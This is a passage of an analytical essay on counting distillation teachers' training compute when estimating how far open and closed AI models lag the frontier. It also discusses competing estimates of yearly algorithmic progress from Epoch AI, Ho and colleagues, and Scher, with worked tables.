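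Developers usually don't publish the compute used to train these teachers, and including it can change the figure for a small closed model as much as for any of R1's students. Suppose a lab trains a small model with 10²⁵ FLOP and distills it from a teacher trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model's cumulative compute is 51 times its student-only compute, and using the lower figure would make the lab look remarkably efficient.

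An internal teacher can also make the compute frontier look lower than it is. If a lab's largest unreleased model took twice as much compute as its largest released one, measuring from the released model understates every open model's compute lag by about five months. To be consistent, an analyst who adds Claude's training compute to Kimi's total must also add Opus's to Sonnet's.

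## How the counting rule changes estimates of the lag

Adding R1's training compute to its students' totals shortens their compute lags by 3 to 23 months. Their capability lags stay the same because test scores don't depend on how FLOP are counted. The table converts the ratio of cumulative to student-only compute into months, assuming frontier compute grows fourfold, fivefold or sixfold a year.

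| Student | Cumulative ÷ student-only | Months off the lag, g = 4 | Months off the lag, g = 5 | Months off the lag, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 22.5 | 27 | 23 | 21 |
| 7B | 5.6 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| 8B | 5.8 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| 14B | 3.3 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 32B | 2.0 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 70B | 1.6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Using the older, higher estimate of R1-Zero's RL compute would raise the fivefold figures to 24 months for the 1.5B student and 6 months for the 32B student. The growth rate is a larger source of error for the small students. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶. Those estimates imply growth of about 3.9× a year, near the slow end of the range, although the Grok 4 figure is speculative.

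Counting the teacher also narrows the gap between the smallest student's lag and the largest student's, from 27 months to 7.

Even under the full count, the largest cumulative total for any of the six students, 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70B model, is less than half of GPT-4's training compute. Each student therefore had a compute lag of at least 22 months under any of the counts when DeepSeek released them in January 2025. Yet the 7B student roughly matched GPT-4o, then eight months old, on science questions. The teacher's compute accounts for only part of the difference between the student's compute lag and its performance lag.

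That difference is a measure of apparent efficiency. If frontier compute multiplies by g every year and both lags are in months, then

compute saving = g^((compute lag − capability lag) ÷ 12)

The saving is the compute the frontier was using when it first reached the model's score, divided by the compute counted for the model. If a model has a compute lag of 36 months and a capability lag of 12 months, then at g = 5 its developer seems to have needed 25 times less compute than the frontier did. If counting the teacher's compute cuts the compute lag to 24 months, the saving falls to fivefold. Counting more compute always makes a model look closer to the frontier in compute and less efficient, by the same amount on a logarithmic scale.

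### Students of the frontier model

Full attribution fails when the teacher is the closed frontier model itself. The student's total compute is then T plus its own training compute, which is more than the frontier model's T. The ratio r therefore falls below 1, its logarithm is negative, and the estimated lag is zero or less.

Suppose someone distilled Grok 4 into a 7-billion-parameter model with the same base as R1's 7B student. The new student's total compute would be 5.008 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the formula would place it about eight hours ahead of the frontier. Any small student would get nearly the same result, however badly it scored. Counting the compute of the frontier model's own teachers wouldn't fix this, because the same compute would also be added to the student's total.

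A counting rule that always gives a lag of zero cannot show whether a developer could build such a model alone. Under this rule, a group with one rented server and access to a frontier model would have no compute lag, but it could not make another model of that standard if the provider cut off its access.

Full attribution comes closer to measuring a developer's independent capacity when the developer trained the teacher. DeepSeek pretrained V3, so it controlled almost all of the 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP counted for its 1.5B student. If an outsider made a copy of that student, the same total would reflect DeepSeek's capacity, not the outsider's. To estimate what a developer can do alone, an analyst should look at the largest run the developer has done itself, and at counterfactual compute where an experiment allows an estimate.

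Splitting T among students avoids the automatic zero but does not fix the problem, because the estimated lag then grows with the number of students even if no developer becomes less capable. If Grok 4 had two students, each would be about five months behind. If it had 25, each would be two years behind.

### Catching up and overtaking

A student's dependence on its teacher matters most for developers with less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how companies with about a tenth of the frontier's compute could make up for the gap. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. The essay argues that only invention could take them past the frontier. The other two help them catch up, which could still make it easier to overtake the leaders later.

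A method narrows the gap only if it helps poorer labs more than richer ones. Inventing new methods probably doesn't do this, since testing ideas takes compute and richer labs have more of it. Copying is faster than inventing, but the leaders can copy too, and open models make it easy for them to learn from their followers. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders would keep improving in that time.

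Distillation does help the follower. From the scores of R1's students, Epoch AI infers that it saves several times the pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude on MATH. This gap suggests that the saving is specific to particular tests, so Epoch AI also looks for models that kept most of a teacher's ability across many tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but its developers changed other things too, so the sixfold saving is an upper bound on what distillation contributed. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they are based on, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

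Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by several times without closing it. If "several" means three, a follower that would otherwise be 17 months behind would perform like one 9 months behind. Epoch AI doesn't expect a larger effect, partly because distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, and because frontier labs can keep their strongest models to themselves. It also notes that small student models lose some ability, and cites Lambert's argument that developers still need large-scale RL.

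The essay mistakenly says that the models distilled from R1 learned from its full output probabilities. They learned from text alone, which strengthens the case that rivals can gain from a closed model.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) qualifies the claim that a follower can only catch up. It reports that in pretraining, teachers weaker than their students still improved them, and that larger teachers did not always produce better students. In a run with 300 billion training tokens, a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher produced a better student than an 8-billion-parameter one. A developer could therefore use today's models to help train a stronger one. But the leader can do the same with its own older models, so the result gives the follower no particular advantage in overtaking it. The models tested were also far smaller than frontier models.

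The limit affects how researchers measure "effective compute", which is a developer's actual compute multiplied by its efficiency gain, so that better methods count as more compute. An Epoch AI essay on software progress points out that the measure breaks down for distilled models. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets others reach existing levels of ability with less compute, but it does not let the leader reach a new level with the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

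### Two estimates of falling compute requirements

Researchers disagree about whether distilled models belong in estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, leave them out of the main analysis. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when C equals D. They then relate capability to training compute:

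C = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimate k from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and get 0.168. With k fixed, they work out b for other models and find that it rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier of capability. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

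They dropped distilled models because a teacher's compute could distort the relationship between a model's score and its final training run. But they acknowledge that labs often don't disclose distillation, and that even a frontier model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. In an appendix they put the distilled models back. The estimate became about 5× a year, with a wider range of uncertainty. (The rounded inputs they print would give 6×, so the two results may not differ at all.)

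Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got much higher figures from models released between 2023 and 2025, as summarized in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score thresholds, he picked out every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through those models to estimate the yearly fall in compute. The median fall across thresholds was 16× a year. An average weighted toward the thresholds he trusted most was 57×, rounded to 60× in the title.

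Scher calls it unprincipled to leave distilled models out of an estimate of catch-up. Later developers can normally use existing models to write training data, so the savings are part of what makes catching up fast. He accepts that a provider can remove some of those savings by restricting access.

He is right if the question is how soon others will reach an existing level of ability. The teacher already exists in that case, so counting its training compute again would overstate how much compute the next developer needs. Ho and colleagues were asking how much ability a final training run produces at the frontier, where no stronger teacher is available, so leaving out distilled models suits their question better.

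The table also shows roughly how many months a developer with a tenth of the compute would have to wait for improved methods to make up the difference.

| Estimate | Distilled models | Yearly fall in compute | Wait with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Left out | 6× | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Included | 5× | 17 months |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | Left out | 10× (median) | 12 months |
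| Scher, median | Included | 16× | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Included | 57× | 7 months |

The direct method resembles Scher's. Ho and colleagues tracked the least compute that later models needed to enter each narrow band of capability. The results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, so Ho and colleagues trusted them less than the main estimate. Switching to this method changed the central estimate more than restoring the distilled models did. Most of the gap between 6× and 16× therefore seems to come from how the researchers drew their trend lines, and distillation may explain only a small part.

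Both groups count only the student's compute, so growing use of teachers shows up as progress. The measured rate equals the rate under cumulative compute multiplied by the yearly growth in the ratio of cumulative to student-only compute. If that ratio doubled every year, a fivefold yearly improvement would look like a tenfold one. Epoch AI's essay gives this as one reason measured progress is so fast. Its author guesses that the true figure for all training is about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. He doubts that distillation is the whole explanation, because studies that try to exclude it still find very fast progress.

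### Shah's objections and Scher's replies

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, challenged Scher's analysis in the discussion that followed. He first argued that the high rates came from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used a lot of compute for their ability. Later models could match them with far less compute, but in his view this would be weak evidence of catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. He proposed treating matching those two models and catching up with the three companies as separate facts.

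Scher reran the numbers without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year, and the median stayed at 16×. Shah agreed that his claim had been wrong, though he thought the drop in the average was large for such a small change in the data.

Shah's second objection, which was harder to answer, was that a method so sensitive to small choices could not be reliable. Scher's individual slopes ranged from about 2× to almost 30,000× a year, and some of the alternative versions gave far larger numbers. Scher replied that the spread should lower confidence in any one number, but that most of the slopes were still above 3× a year, the older estimate he had started from.

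The steepest slope illustrates the weakness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same threshold with much less compute. On a line that starts with Grok 3, that difference looks like rapid progress, but it mostly shows that the two companies were not equally efficient. Ho and colleagues give a similar example with Grok 4 and GPT-5, which performed about equally and were released a month apart. Their compute differed roughly fivefold, which would imply a 5¹²-fold improvement per year.

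Shah also thought the data overstated catch-up for other reasons. Newer developers may train more directly for the benchmarks, and the questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models also save compute in training partly by using more of it to answer. Scher accepted the first two points as important limitations. He answered the third by arguing that reasoning is an algorithmic improvement like any other, but he agreed that comparing models that use very different amounts of compute to answer could be unfair.

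By the end of their exchange, Shah and Scher disagreed less than the headline figures suggest. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up, and he criticized the older, pretraining-based estimates for leaving out distillation and post-training. They therefore disagreed mainly about how well the data could measure the rate. The case for including distilled models in a catch-up estimate still holds, but the 57× figure looks weak.

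### One pair of Qwen models

Scher checked his trend against two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months apart. He estimated 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the older model and 7.8 × 10²³ for the newer one, adding 10% to each for post-training. The newer model scored higher with one-eleventh of the compute. At his trend's rate of 57× a year, an elevenfold reduction would take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the trend.

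But the *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists the newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, among the smaller models that the Qwen team trained by distillation. It gives the teacher as either Qwen3-32B or the flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B. The next table recalculates the pair's compute with the teacher included, adding the same 10% to the teacher's compute.

| Compute counted for Qwen3-30B-A3B | Total (FLOP) | Saving compared with Qwen2.5-72B | Implied yearly rate |
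|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 7.8 × 10²³ | 11× | 46× |
| Its own training and Qwen3-235B-A22B | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| Its own training and Qwen3-32B | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.02× | About 1× |

Counting the flagship as the teacher shortens the newer model's compute lag by about 15 months and removes most of the compute saving. Counting the 32B model, which took more compute to train because it isn't a mixture of experts, removes nearly all of the saving.

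The result would be even stranger if the count included models that wrote training data. The Qwen team used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of Qwen3's pretraining text. If the 72-billion-parameter version wrote any of them, its training compute would count toward the newer model's cumulative total. With the flagship also counted, that total would be 1.46 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1.7 times the older model's. Under full attribution, a model can never show a compute saving over its own ancestor, and a model distilled from a frontier model can never show a lag, because each total includes the earlier model's compute.

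The 1.4-fold figure is also a poor estimate of what changed between the two generations. Scher also compared the base versions, which had not yet been through any distillation from the new Qwen flagship, and found them very close in ability, so most of the elevenfold saving came before distillation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* attributes much of the saving to design. Its mixture-of-experts base models used a fifth as many active parameters as its conventional ones and performed about as well.

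The Qwen team's test on an 8-billion-parameter model supports the same conclusion. Replacing on-policy distillation with RL would have added less than 3% to that model's total compute, if RL could have reached the same scores. A similar increase for Qwen3-30B-A3B would leave the saving at almost 11×. So 11× is probably closer to the counterfactual saving than 1.4×, although it leaves out the contribution of text from Qwen2.5 models.

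### The forecast for September 2026

Scher used his estimate to make a forecast that others could check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index on 29 September 2025, with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Scher predicted how little compute a model would need to reach 65 a year later, and Shah gave his own figures using the same data.

| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied fall in a year |
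|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | 13× |

The date has passed, but neither of them appears to have published a result. The forecast may be hard to score because Scher expected the index to change its benchmarks, and a score of 65 on a revised index would not mean the same thing.

Another index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), allows a rough comparison. It applies the method of Ho and colleagues to current data. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V3.2 at 146.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, at 144.9, a difference well within the margin of error. Qwen 3.5 Flash has about 3 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, its training took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a sixth of the DeepSeek model's compute and falls inside both forecasters' intervals, but the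 token count is a guess.

The outcome also depends on the counting rule. Both forecasts concern a model's own training compute. Under full attribution, any model with Qwen3-235B-A22B as a teacher would start at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the figure for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, so it could not count as an improvement. Anyone resolving the forecast should therefore report the winning model's known teachers alongside its FLOP count.

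### A lag without a compute count

Using scores alone to measure the lag avoids the counting problem. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The open models scored an average of 8 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

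The four-month estimate depends on a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up. To allow for noise, the researchers resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index. They counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If its central estimate had to be higher, the average lag would be six months. The stricter test therefore lengthens the estimated lag by half, even with no change in how distillation is counted.

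Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores, and that closed labs do not release all their best models. Later results show longer lags for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

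Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, shows how much compute lag and capability lag can differ. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than GPT-4's, so its compute lag at release was at least 34 months. Its ECI score was 148.2, below the 150.0 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released almost six months earlier.

If Kimi K2.5 had a teacher trained with as much compute as GPT-5, which Epoch AI speculatively puts at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, counting that teacher would multiply its total by 12 and take about 19 months off its compute lag. Its capability lag would still be almost six months. Its roughly elevenfold saving compared with GPT-5 would disappear, since its total would include slightly more compute than GPT-5 used. An analyst who reported only the compute lag would conclude that the developer had drawn much closer, while one who reported only the saving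 would conclude that it had lost its advantage.

A score-based lag still includes whatever the model gained from its teachers. It measures how long after a closed release the public gets something similar, not how long the gap would be if open developers had no closed models to learn from. Removing distilled models from the comparison would be one way to estimate that, but Anthropic has alleged distillation by the developers of almost all the leading open models in Epoch AI's data, and outsiders cannot tell which models to remove.

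### The same rule for closed models

Closed labs also distill small models, but these hardly affect the four-month figure. The capability frontier consists of the highest-scoring models, and a "mini" model normally scores below the full-sized model released with it. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini an ECI of 145.6, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. The gap between o4-mini (146.9) and the full version of o3 (147.3) is much smaller, but dropping either mini model would not change the frontier.

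Closed teachers matter more in a comparison of compute, especially if an analyst counts teachers on one side only. Suppose that an open model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and had a teacher that took 6 × 10²⁵. The closed frontier model took 5 × 10²⁶, and its developer distilled it partly from an unreleased model that took 10²⁷. The compute lag at fivefold growth is then

| | Closed model's teacher left out | Closed model's teacher counted |
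|---|---|---|
| Open model's teacher left out | 33 months | 41 months |
| Open model's teacher counted | 15 months | 23 months |

The estimates from the two consistent counts differ by 10 months, and those from the two inconsistent counts differ by 26. Outsiders are more likely to make the mistake that gives 15 months, because they often know or suspect which teacher an open model used but rarely know what a closed lab used internally. The capability lag between the two models would be the same in all four cells.
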